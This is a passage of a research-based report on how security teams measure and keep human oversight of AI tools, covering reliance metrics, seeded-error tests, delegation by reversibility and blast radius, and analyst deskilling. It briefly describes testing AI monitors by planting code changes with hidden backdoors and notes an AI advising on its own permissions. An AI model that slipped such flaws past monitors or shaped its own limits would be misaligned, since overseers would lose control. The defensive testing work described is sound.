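Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the AI gave no explanations, participants switched to its correct advice after 30% of their wrong answers (relative AI reliance) and kept 72% of their correct answers when its advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched about as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), which suggests that most simply stuck with their first answer. The researchers, however, took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

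Results were somewhat better in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists. When the AI contradicted people's first judgement, they switched to correct advice in 34% of cases and to wrong advice in 20%. The gap between these two rates, rather than either rate alone, shows how well people tell good advice from bad.

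Asking staff how much they trust the tool is not a substitute for measuring how much they rely on it. In the hotel experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance to 39%, but average trust hardly differed between the groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, also treats the two as separate.

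Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the work, which is the method's one large drawback. Such a test will probably understate how much people rely on a tool that puts its verdict at the top of the ticket.

### Weight of advice

Weight of advice suits numerical judgements such as risk scores and patch deadlines. Suppose an analyst rates an alert at 30 out of 100, the AI gives it 80, and she settles on 60. The weight is (60 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30) = 0.6. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. Weight of advice measures the weight people actually give, whereas the α in the delegation formula described earlier sets such a weight in advance.

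The nearest equivalent for verdicts is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions people switched to agree with the system, divided by the number on which they initially disagreed with it.

Weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can be extreme when the two are close. An analyst who goes from 50 to 56 after the AI suggests 52 has a weight of 3. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the team copied the AI and the other half ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether the advice was good.

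### Influence in the phishing trial

Influence comes closest to the first question of the working test, whether the outcome would have changed if the output had been different. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts labeled malicious emails correctly 88% of the time when the agent had done so and 54% when it had not. The agent's influence was therefore 88 − 54 = 34 percentage points. It would have been about zero if analysts had ignored the verdicts and 100 if they had always followed them.

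The emails with correct verdicts and those with wrong verdicts were about equally difficult. Bono created the wrong verdicts using the same collection of malicious emails, and unaided analysts recognised 82% of one set and 83% of the other. Most of the influence came from wrong verdicts. Compared with the unaided analysts, people who saw a correct verdict did 6 percentage points better, and people who saw a wrong one did 29 points worse.

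For harmless emails, the same subtraction overstates the agent's influence. Analysts called these emails harmless 86% of the time when the agent did too and 46% when it did not, a gap of 40 points. But the harmless emails Bono chose for wrong verdicts were harder. Unaided analysts got 52% of them right, against 65% of the others. Subtracting this 13-point difference leaves about 27 points, so a team without an unaided group would have overstated the influence by almost half.

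The 34 points may reflect the order of the queue as well as the label. High influence becomes a problem when wrong advice sways people nearly as much as right advice does.

### Running a seeded-error test

Real errors are usually too rare for a team to measure quickly whether people still decide. The team can instead use seeded errors, which are outputs it knows are wrong and places in the workflow, with safeguards, to see whether reviewers catch them.

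US medical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper proposes that AI companies run a similar test by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting the share that both AI monitors and staff miss. The paper also reports that nobody has yet run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Bono's trial and Anthropic's planted command used hired participants, which is easier to arrange but doesn't show how a company's own staff behave in their daily work.

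A team could run its own test as follows:

1. Choose mistakes the tool could plausibly make, preferably ones it has made before. The explanation has to fit as well. When Bono planted a wrong verdict on a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, he attached the explanation the agent had given for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. The reviewer must also be able to find the evidence that exposes the mistake, or the test measures luck.
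2. Give the same cases to a few reviewers without the AI's output. If they miss just as many, the cases are hard and the advice is not to blame.
3. Make sure that a missed error can't do harm. Replay an old attack instead of hiding a current one, and put code flaws in a branch that nobody can merge. Someone outside the review team should hold the list of seeded cases, cancel any approval before it takes effect, and stop the test during a real incident. That person also has to intercept correct escalations, so that nobody wakes a colleague at 3 a.m. for an invented attack.
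4. Tell staff that tests occur, what they are for and who will see the results, but not when they will happen. A team that plants errors secretly will lose its reviewers' trust when they find out, and they will find out.
5. Show reviewers each seeded error soon after they decide, particularly if they missed it. Then remove it from the ticket history, because a tool that learns from past tickets could otherwise treat it as a precedent.

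Choosing which errors to test with deserves the most thought. In 2019 the GAO, the US government's audit office, recommended that the agency responsible for airport security consider risk when choosing scenarios for covert tests. In a SOC, this would usually mean testing with more wrong "benign" verdicts on compromised accounts and fewer on marketing emails.

### Sample size and what the result means

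Suppose reviewers catch 22 of 40 seeded errors, or 55%. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share caught and n the number of seeded errors. Here it comes to about 15 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% range from about 40% to 69%. The team can't yet say whether its reviewers catch most errors or fewer than half. With 160 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the range would shrink to about 47% to 63%.

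Even a team that catches 20 out of 20 errors could miss about one in seven in the long run. This estimate assumes that each result is independent, so 40 errors shown to the same two people are weaker evidence about the team than 40 errors spread across everyone.

Results for individuals are mostly noise, so they are a poor basis for discipline. An analyst who catches 55% of errors in the long run will, by chance, catch one or none of five seeded errors about 13% of the time.

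The team can then estimate how many real errors it misses. With 50 real errors a month and a catch rate of 55%, about 22 get through, though the range above means it could be anywhere from 15 to 30. This estimate only works if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. In 2005, the GAO gave a similar warning about covert tests at airports, which it considered an indicator of performance but not a comprehensive measure.

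The team should also check how often the same reviewers reject correct advice. Catching 22 of 40 errors is respectable if they reject 1% of correct advice, but less so if they reject 30%, because they may just be rejecting advice often, whether or not it is correct.

The share of errors that get past both software and people is useful for judging overall safety, but it can hide weak human review. Suppose automatic checks stop 30 of 40 seeded flaws and reviewers catch four of the remaining ten. Only 15% of the flaws get through, even though reviewers miss six of the ten that reach them.

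Finally, the team can use its logs to separate reviewers who never opened the record that contradicted the AI from those who opened it and drew the wrong conclusion. The first group may lack time or the habit of checking, while the second may need training or a clearer display of the evidence.

### Seeding changes how people look

A seeded error also reminds reviewers that errors exist, so the test changes what it measures. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for rare targets, such as a weapon in a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

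People don't seem to become worse at recognising targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity (how well people tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a target). Rarity made people want more evidence, but it had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average effect may be overstated.

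The standard formulas are

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Applied to the phishing trial's rates for the kinds of email that the agent marked as harmless, they give unaided analysts (83% caught, 35% false alarms) a sensitivity of 1.3 and a criterion of −0.3. Analysts who saw the verdict (54% and 14%) had a sensitivity of 1.2 and a criterion of 0.5.

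These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that analysts with the verdict could tell the emails apart almost as well as those without it, and mainly wanted more evidence before calling an email malicious. This may be partly because only one of the last 20 emails in their queue was malicious.

If people miss targets because they are rare, adding more should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a letter among similar shapes, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, students found 74% of the targets in the ordinary trials with the extra trials mixed in and 69% without them. False alarms did not increase.

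However, the benefit depended on which letters appeared in the extra trials. When students had to look for both a T and an O and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials. By analogy, if a team plants only phishing emails, its reviewers may get better at spotting phishing but not at noticing a missing log. Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing log files, so these results give teams a reason to vary the seeded errors but don't establish how reviewers would perform.

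Other research is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that were tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

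Airports have used the method during real screening for years, through threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and other threats to the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

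Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than those at airports without it, and found their work more engaging. Those airports may have differed in other ways, and the US keeps its performance data secret, so it is hard to tell how much the system helps. In 2016, the GAO reported that US airports had not sent all their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the use of the results for training.

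For a technical team, the size of the effect will depend on how reliable its tool is. If 1,000 outputs contain 50 genuine errors, adding 40 seeded ones raises the error rate from 5% to about 9%. If they contain only five, the same 40 would make errors nearly nine times as common. The catch rate from a two-week test could then be much higher than the rate for the rest of the year. Seeding a few errors every week throughout the year gives a more realistic figure and may also keep people alert.

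Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback on planted targets, especially missed ones. A team can give this feedback without telling reviewers they were right after every routine approval.

### What no measure shows

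None of these measures can show whether a reviewer used her own judgement in a single case. Suppose an analyst approves a correct "benign" verdict after four minutes. The ticket looks the same whether she checked the evidence and agreed, or glanced at it, trusted the tool and spent the rest of the time on email. Even a log showing that she opened the right record doesn't prove that she evaluated it, because some of the students in the eye-tracking experiment looked directly at a target and still missed it.

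Influence also can't be measured for a single decision. To know whether the agent's verdict determined an analyst's decision on a particular email, we would need to know what the same analyst would have decided at the same moment with the opposite verdict, and that can't be observed. The 34-point difference in the phishing trial could mean that every analyst was open to persuasion on a third of the emails, or that a third of the analysts followed the agent every time.

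An auditor can report that reviewers in a queue miss about 45% of seeded errors, but she can't conclude from this that the analyst who closed a particular ticket deferred to the tool. Writing that in an incident report would be unfair.

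## Arranging reviews and handing decisions over openly

If a team finds that its reviewers miss half of the seeded errors, it can ask them to try harder. It can also change which decisions reach them and when they see the AI's advice. The best arrangement depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, so the team should first sort its actions by that harm and then choose an arrangement for each class.

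### Sorting actions

A team can sort most actions by whether it can undo them and how much of the organisation they would affect if they were wrong (their blast radius).

In his CyberScoop article, Bougioukas recommends answering these questions separately. His example is isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a company's network. An engineer can undo this by reconnecting the server, but isolating it at the wrong moment could stop work across the organisation. Wiping a single test laptop, by contrast, is permanent but affects only one person.

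A single risk score can hide this difference. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe a system that simulates an AI's proposed repairs to a failing online service and decides which ones to carry out. It gives each repair a score:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the repair's estimated blast radius, and Bmax is the largest among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The value r, between 0 and 1, measures how easily someone can reverse that type of repair. By default, the system carries out repairs that score 0.6 or more and sends the rest to a person.

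Restoring an earlier configuration has an r of 0.9, so even with the largest blast radius of all the proposals, it scores 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9 and goes ahead. Under this rule, a person would never review a configuration change of this type, however many services it might disrupt. The score also measures each repair only against the others, so the least harmful of several very harmful repairs can pass. A separate limit would prevent both problems. For example, it could bar automatic repairs from affecting more than one service, however easy they are to undo.

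*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting or reversing mistakes is not enough for actions that are both permanent and very harmful. Either the agent must have no permission to take these actions, or they must go through a separate route with its own authorisation.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a SOC agent, similarly limits the agent to reversible actions, such as ending a user's session, when it works alone. For each action it proposes, the agent must also write a script that an analyst can run with one click to undo it. Reconnecting a server doesn't recover the hours staff were unable to work, so the design also simulates each action first to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates internet names into addresses.

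### Choosing who decides

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for dividing security work between people and AI, adds three more considerations: how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence what the AI sees. Together with reversibility and blast radius, these help a team choose between four arrangements:

- **Open delegation**, with limits and a sample checked afterwards, suits urgent actions that are easy to undo and affect little.
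- **Review after the output** suits work that is easier to check than to do.
- **Judgement before the output** suits serious decisions when there is time for a competent person to form her own view.
- **A human decision without AI advice** suits cases in which an attacker may have misled the AI, the advice would save little, or the decision concerns the AI's own limits.

The table applies them to six actions. It draws partly on the framework's examples, which are based on argument rather than experiments, so a team should adapt it to its own systems.

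| Action | Can the team undo it? | Blast radius | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside internet address for an hour | Yes, automatically | Usually small | Open delegation | An attack may move faster than a reviewer |
| Merge a routine bug fix | Yes | One service | Review after the output | The reviewer can read the change and test it |
| Change how customers log in | The code, but not a theft of data | Every customer | Judgement before the output | An AI's draft could settle the design before anyone considers alternatives |
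| Isolate a domain controller | Yes | The whole company | Judgement before the output | Someone has to weigh the outage against the attack |
| Permanently delete old backups | No | Possibly the whole company | Human decision without AI advice | The decision is rare and never urgent, so advice would save little |
| Give an agent wider permissions | Yes, but not what it does in the meantime | Depends on the permissions | Human decision without AI advice | The AI would be advising on its own limits |

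Even the delegation in the first row needs limits. Bougioukas points out that a malicious address may belong to a cloud service the company's own systems depend on, so the delegation should exclude such addresses. The target also matters as much as the command. The same command can isolate a domain controller or an intern's laptop, and a team could reasonably delegate isolating the laptop.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published similar guidance on AI agents. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, it recommends starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents more autonomy only as security controls mature, and keeping meaningful human oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions". Under that wording, a high-impact action calls for oversight even if it is easy to undo.

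### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking for a person's judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that interrupts a quick, habitual answer and makes the person think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

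In alert triage, the ticket could show the evidence but hide the AI's verdict. The analyst would mark the alert as benign, uncertain or malicious and name the record that most influenced her. The system would then save her answer and reveal the AI's, and she would recheck the evidence if the two differed.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in a study where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

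The method also has drawbacks. The designs that reduce overreliance most tend to frustrate people most. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on a tool for investigating intrusion alerts, warns that delaying an AI's recommendation may lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little. Hurried analysts could also enter "uncertain" every time and then copy the AI's verdict. A team would notice this from the share of first answers marked "uncertain", but the risk is still a good reason to use the method only for decisions that justify the extra work.

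### Independent judgements and a second person

Berger and colleagues tested a stricter method, in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case independently.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and her answer breaks the tie.

The study reused ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets covered medical diagnosis and three covered online reviews. The others covered deepfake videos, true and false headlines, and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. None involved a cybersecurity task.

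Berger and colleagues simulated the method rather than running it live. For each case, they formed every possible pair of judgements from people who had worked without AI and calculated how often the three steps would have produced the right answer. They then compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall and by 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. In the two datasets closest to security work, the gain was about 4.6 points for deepfakes and 3 points for headlines, but the headline result was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

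A formula from the study helps to explain the advantage. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If p is 0.8 and a is 0.9, the accuracy is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or about 93%. People who see the advice often keep a wrong first answer even when the AI is right. At the average switching rates described earlier, the same people would be right only about 85% of the time after seeing the advice.

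Part of the gain probably comes from having a second person rather than from independence itself. The study compared the method with one advised person working alone, so it can't show how well an advised person would have done with a colleague to settle disagreements.

The method also adds work, because a second person was needed in 20% to 49% of cases, so 100 cases would take 120 to 149 human judgements. The first person also loses the time that seeing the AI's verdict would save. At the speeds for harmless emails in Bono's phishing trial, 100 emails would take about three hours with the verdicts shown, and a little over five with independent judgements and 30 ties. The method saves work only for organisations that already ask several people to vote. Compared with a human majority vote, it needed 28% to 44% fewer judgements and was up to 10 points more accurate, according to *The hybrid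 confirmation tree* (2026).

The skill of the person who settles disagreements matters. People paired with a weak second judge did slightly worse than they would have with AI advice, while those paired with a strong one did much better. A SOC could therefore give every case to a junior analyst and send only the disagreements to a senior colleague. The senior colleague should not see the earlier answers either, because the second judgements in the study were also independent.

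The most worrying result for security teams is that, when the AI was wrong, the independent method was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

A SOC that mainly fears a wrong "benign" verdict could therefore use the third step to investigate every disagreement fully instead of settling it by a vote. This would take longer and would still miss an attack that both the analyst and the AI considered harmless.

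### When explanations help

Explanations don't require a second person, and they help most when they make advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. An analyst can check "the employee is travelling" in seconds if the explanation links to the booking. If the explanation is only that the login "is consistent with business travel", she has to search for the booking herself or trust the tool.

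The second kind of explanation can make matters worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. Its experiment therefore gave people supporting explanations only when their trust in the AI was low.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation on a simulated alert screen. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts, four with each style:

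- With a bar showing the AI's confidence, they classified 65% correctly.
- With two or three sentences of reasoning, they classified 71% correctly.
- With a "what if" panel, which showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation, they classified 78% correctly.
- With a confidence bar and further reasoning on request, they classified 82% correctly.

Participants read the written reasoning quickly, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The "what if" panel took the longest and felt like the most work, probably because people had to test the AI's logic themselves.

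The experiment is a reasonable guide to which explanation style to try first, but it doesn't show that any style helps people catch an AI's mistakes. It had no group without explanations, and its published results don't separate wrong recommendations from correct ones. Each percentage is also based on only 96 classifications. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary.

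Berger and colleagues also compared independent judgement with explained advice. Independent judgement was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time. Adding explanations to the AI's advice didn't improve dermatologists' accuracy.

*ContextBuddy* leaves out the recommendation and shows analysts evidence for and against each type of intrusion. Analysts have no verdict to copy, although the tool still selects the evidence they see. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals change analysts' decisions to escalate, so it is hard to say which design works best in a SOC.

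### Testing advice before anyone can follow it

Bad advice in a factory or chemical plant can cause physical damage, so it makes sense to test an advisory system before operators use it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for language models. It assesses a model's recommended action separately from its diagnosis. For example, a model might correctly diagnose that a chemical reactor is losing cooling but recommend a response that relies on a faulty flow sensor.

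Each recommendation has to pass five checks:

1. The record of the recommendation is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is available, up to date and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or passes the problem to someone else.
4. The action follows the plant's procedures and stays within the system's authority.
5. The predicted physical consequences stay within safe limits for a set period.

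A recommendation that fails any check gets no score. The rest get a weighted score, in which the fourth item counts for 20%. With an ordinary average, a recommendation that was perfect except for exceeding the system's authority could still get 80%.

The test also counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. Otherwise, a developer could improve a model's score by training it to recommend an action every time.

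*ADMITBench* is still a proposal with two example plants, a reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any AI model. They stress that passing the test would not be permission to deploy a system. If the engineers who write the rules forget a hazard, a dangerous recommendation can pass. The test also can't measure whether operators would notice bad advice, so a plant would still need to test its operators.

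A test result can also go out of date. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that an AI's model of an industrial process can drift over time, which is a good reason to repeat the test. According to Security on Screen's *NSA, CISA and others release guidance on integrating AI in operational technology*, the guidance also recommends keeping a person in critical decisions, adding fail-safe mechanisms and, where appropriate, sending plant data to a separate AI system. Keeping the AI separate can stop it from changing the plant directly, but an operator who follows its advice without checking it can still make the same change.

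A SOC could use similar checks when a tool recommends isolating a server. The tool would have to supply recent evidence, a list of services that depend on the server and a tested way to reconnect it. If any of these were missing, the tool should recommend asking an analyst instead.

### Would honest automation be safer?

The strongest argument against human review is that it causes delay and catches few errors, so a team would be safer if it automated decisions openly and focused on setting good limits. Anthropic's test of permission prompts supports this, since the automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

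In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, sending more repairs to people delayed recovery. Raising the score a repair needed to go ahead automatically from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the share sent to people from 5% to 80%. The harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of trials in which the system recovered within five minutes fell from 94% to 65%. These figures come from five types of fault in one test system, and they are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that removing the gate altogether made recovery worse.

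*Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and claims that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than carefully checking a sample. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. Suppose a team has about eight hours to supervise 1,000 actions. It can spend 30 seconds on each, or ten minutes on each of 50. If careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the actions they check, the sample catches 5% × 90% = 4.5% of all errors. Quick reviewers would match this by catching one error in 22. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught errors at about three times that rate overall, and at slightly above 4.5% late in a session.

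Sampling also gives the team a fair estimate of the system's error rate, and a reviewer who finds one mistake can look for others like it and correct the rule. But it finds mistakes only after the system has acted. The case for open delegation therefore depends on speed, cost and the quality of the limits, and a team shouldn't expect sampling to catch more errors than review.

Delegation also removes the person who might notice a new kind of case. Every automatic check compares an action with rules written earlier, so it misses situations those rules don't cover. Bougioukas gives examples of facts that experienced staff know but inventories don't record, such as that a seemingly unimportant server supports a critical business process, or that an apparent attack is really an authorised security test.

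This is a good reason to keep people involved, but only if they have the time and evidence to notice such things. An analyst who approves 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each will probably miss most of what they should notice. Defining a delegated class by what it includes is safer than defining it by what it excludes. Suppose a new type of medical device appears on the network. If a rule allows a tool to isolate only Windows laptops, the decision to isolate the device automatically goes to a person, but if the rule allows anything except servers, the tool can isolate it before anyone has thought about it.

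In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 SOC analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred tasks to be handled entirely by people or entirely by automation, and had little interest in anything in between. By contrast, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) criticise existing SOC frameworks for assuming fixed or all-or-nothing levels of autonomy.

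A preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks. But a team can respect it by dividing the cases between people and the tool instead of having both work on each one. For instance, the tool could isolate laptops while people make every decision about servers. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend gradual change, so the team could start with one small class of cases.

An open delegation for that class might read as follows:

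- **Scope:** The response tool may isolate employees' Windows laptops when it detects known ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment).
- **Limits:** It may isolate a laptop for up to four hours, and no more than five laptops at once. It may not isolate the laptops of on-call staff.
- **Undoing it:** Any analyst can reconnect a laptop with one command, which the team tests every month.
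- **Checks:** Each month, the SOC manager examines 20 laptops that the tool isolated and 20 that it examined but left connected.
- **Owner and end date:** The head of security approved this on 1 October. It ends on 31 March unless she renews it.

The five-laptop limit restricts the damage the tool can do and also helps in unfamiliar situations. If the tool is about to isolate a sixth laptop, either the ransomware is spreading quickly or the tool is repeating a mistake, and in both cases it has to call an analyst.

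## Keeping the skill to judge and knowing one's own part

A reviewer who works with AI advice every day can lose the ability to judge a case without it, and can also lose track of how much it shapes her judgement. Either can happen without the other. An experienced analyst may still be able to investigate an intrusion alone, yet believe she reached a verdict independently when she mostly followed the tool. A trainee may know that he relies on the tool for everything and still be unable to work without it.

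### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the system arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results: the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

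The study was observational, and the patients before and after were different people. It also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. But the fall is more striking because the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas and so should have raised detection slightly.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists another objection, that neither adenomas per examination nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. Advanced adenomas didn't fall at all, but the doctors found only about 90 of them in the whole study, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

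A Norwegian trial is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
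| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older, and older patients have more polyps. After adjustment for such differences, neither group was significantly better or worse than before. The trial could still have missed a modest change, partly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

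The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of searching rather than a skill. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was running, and that habit could carry over to days without it. Most SOC analysts are in a similar situation to the Polish doctors, because if their tool is off for one shift, they use it again on the next.

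### Developers learning a new library

Someone who learns a job with AI may never acquire the skill. In a project for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 developers and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

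In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), developers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

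Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How they used it | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
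| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. But Anthropic sells coding assistants, and a result that runs against its commercial interest is somewhat more credible. The company expects a larger effect from agents that do more of the work, but this experiment didn't test them.

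In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for reading problems solved fewer of the later ones without it, and skipped more. An analyst who gives up sooner on a puzzling alert could miss an attack she knows how to find. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false over four weeks. They did better with AI, but their accuracy on new items without it declined from week to week.

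By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit remained after researchers removed the assistant, and found no harm. But the follow-up questions were about the same task, including the root cause participants had proposed, so they may have remembered the assistant's answer without learning how to find answers to new problems.

### What is missing for security analysts

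The direct evidence from security is thin. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) report that people who first classified phishing emails with a language model's help then improved when they worked alone, and conclude that such models could help people build skills. But the participants were not security professionals, and each classified only six emails, three with help and three without. Scores also rose among those who started alone, and no group worked alone throughout, so ordinary practice or easier emails might explain the improvement. In a second test, on network intrusions, participants always worked alone first, so that test can't show what skill people keep after the help ends.

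Bono's phishing trial recruited professional analysts, but each worked through a single queue, so the trial can't show how they would have performed later without the agent. No study appears to have followed SOC analysts for months and then tested them unaided.

This gap matters most for junior staff. Banstola and colleagues report that 10 to 20 student analysts worked alongside two full-time analysts at the university SOC. First-line triage was both the students' job and their training. A student who looks up the owner of a suspicious machine learns where the records are and what normal activity looks like on that network. The AI Companion now does many of those lookups.

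*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that if AI takes over this basic work, the industry will destroy the training ground for its future experts. The paper offers no data on security staff and assumes that the work trains people well. *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons to doubt that assumption. On-the-job training in SOCs often focuses on particular tools, whose complexity can hide the reasoning behind an investigation. Playbooks, which prescribe the steps for each type of incident, leave analysts little room to think for themselves. Closing 50 nearly identical alerts a day may teach a beginner very little after the first week. Handing some of them to AI could free time for better training, if the company uses the time that way.

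A SOC's ordinary records won't show whether trainees are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that it is much easier to see people applying existing skills in usage data than to see them forming new ones. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired. Two trainees who file equally good reports could differ in the same way.

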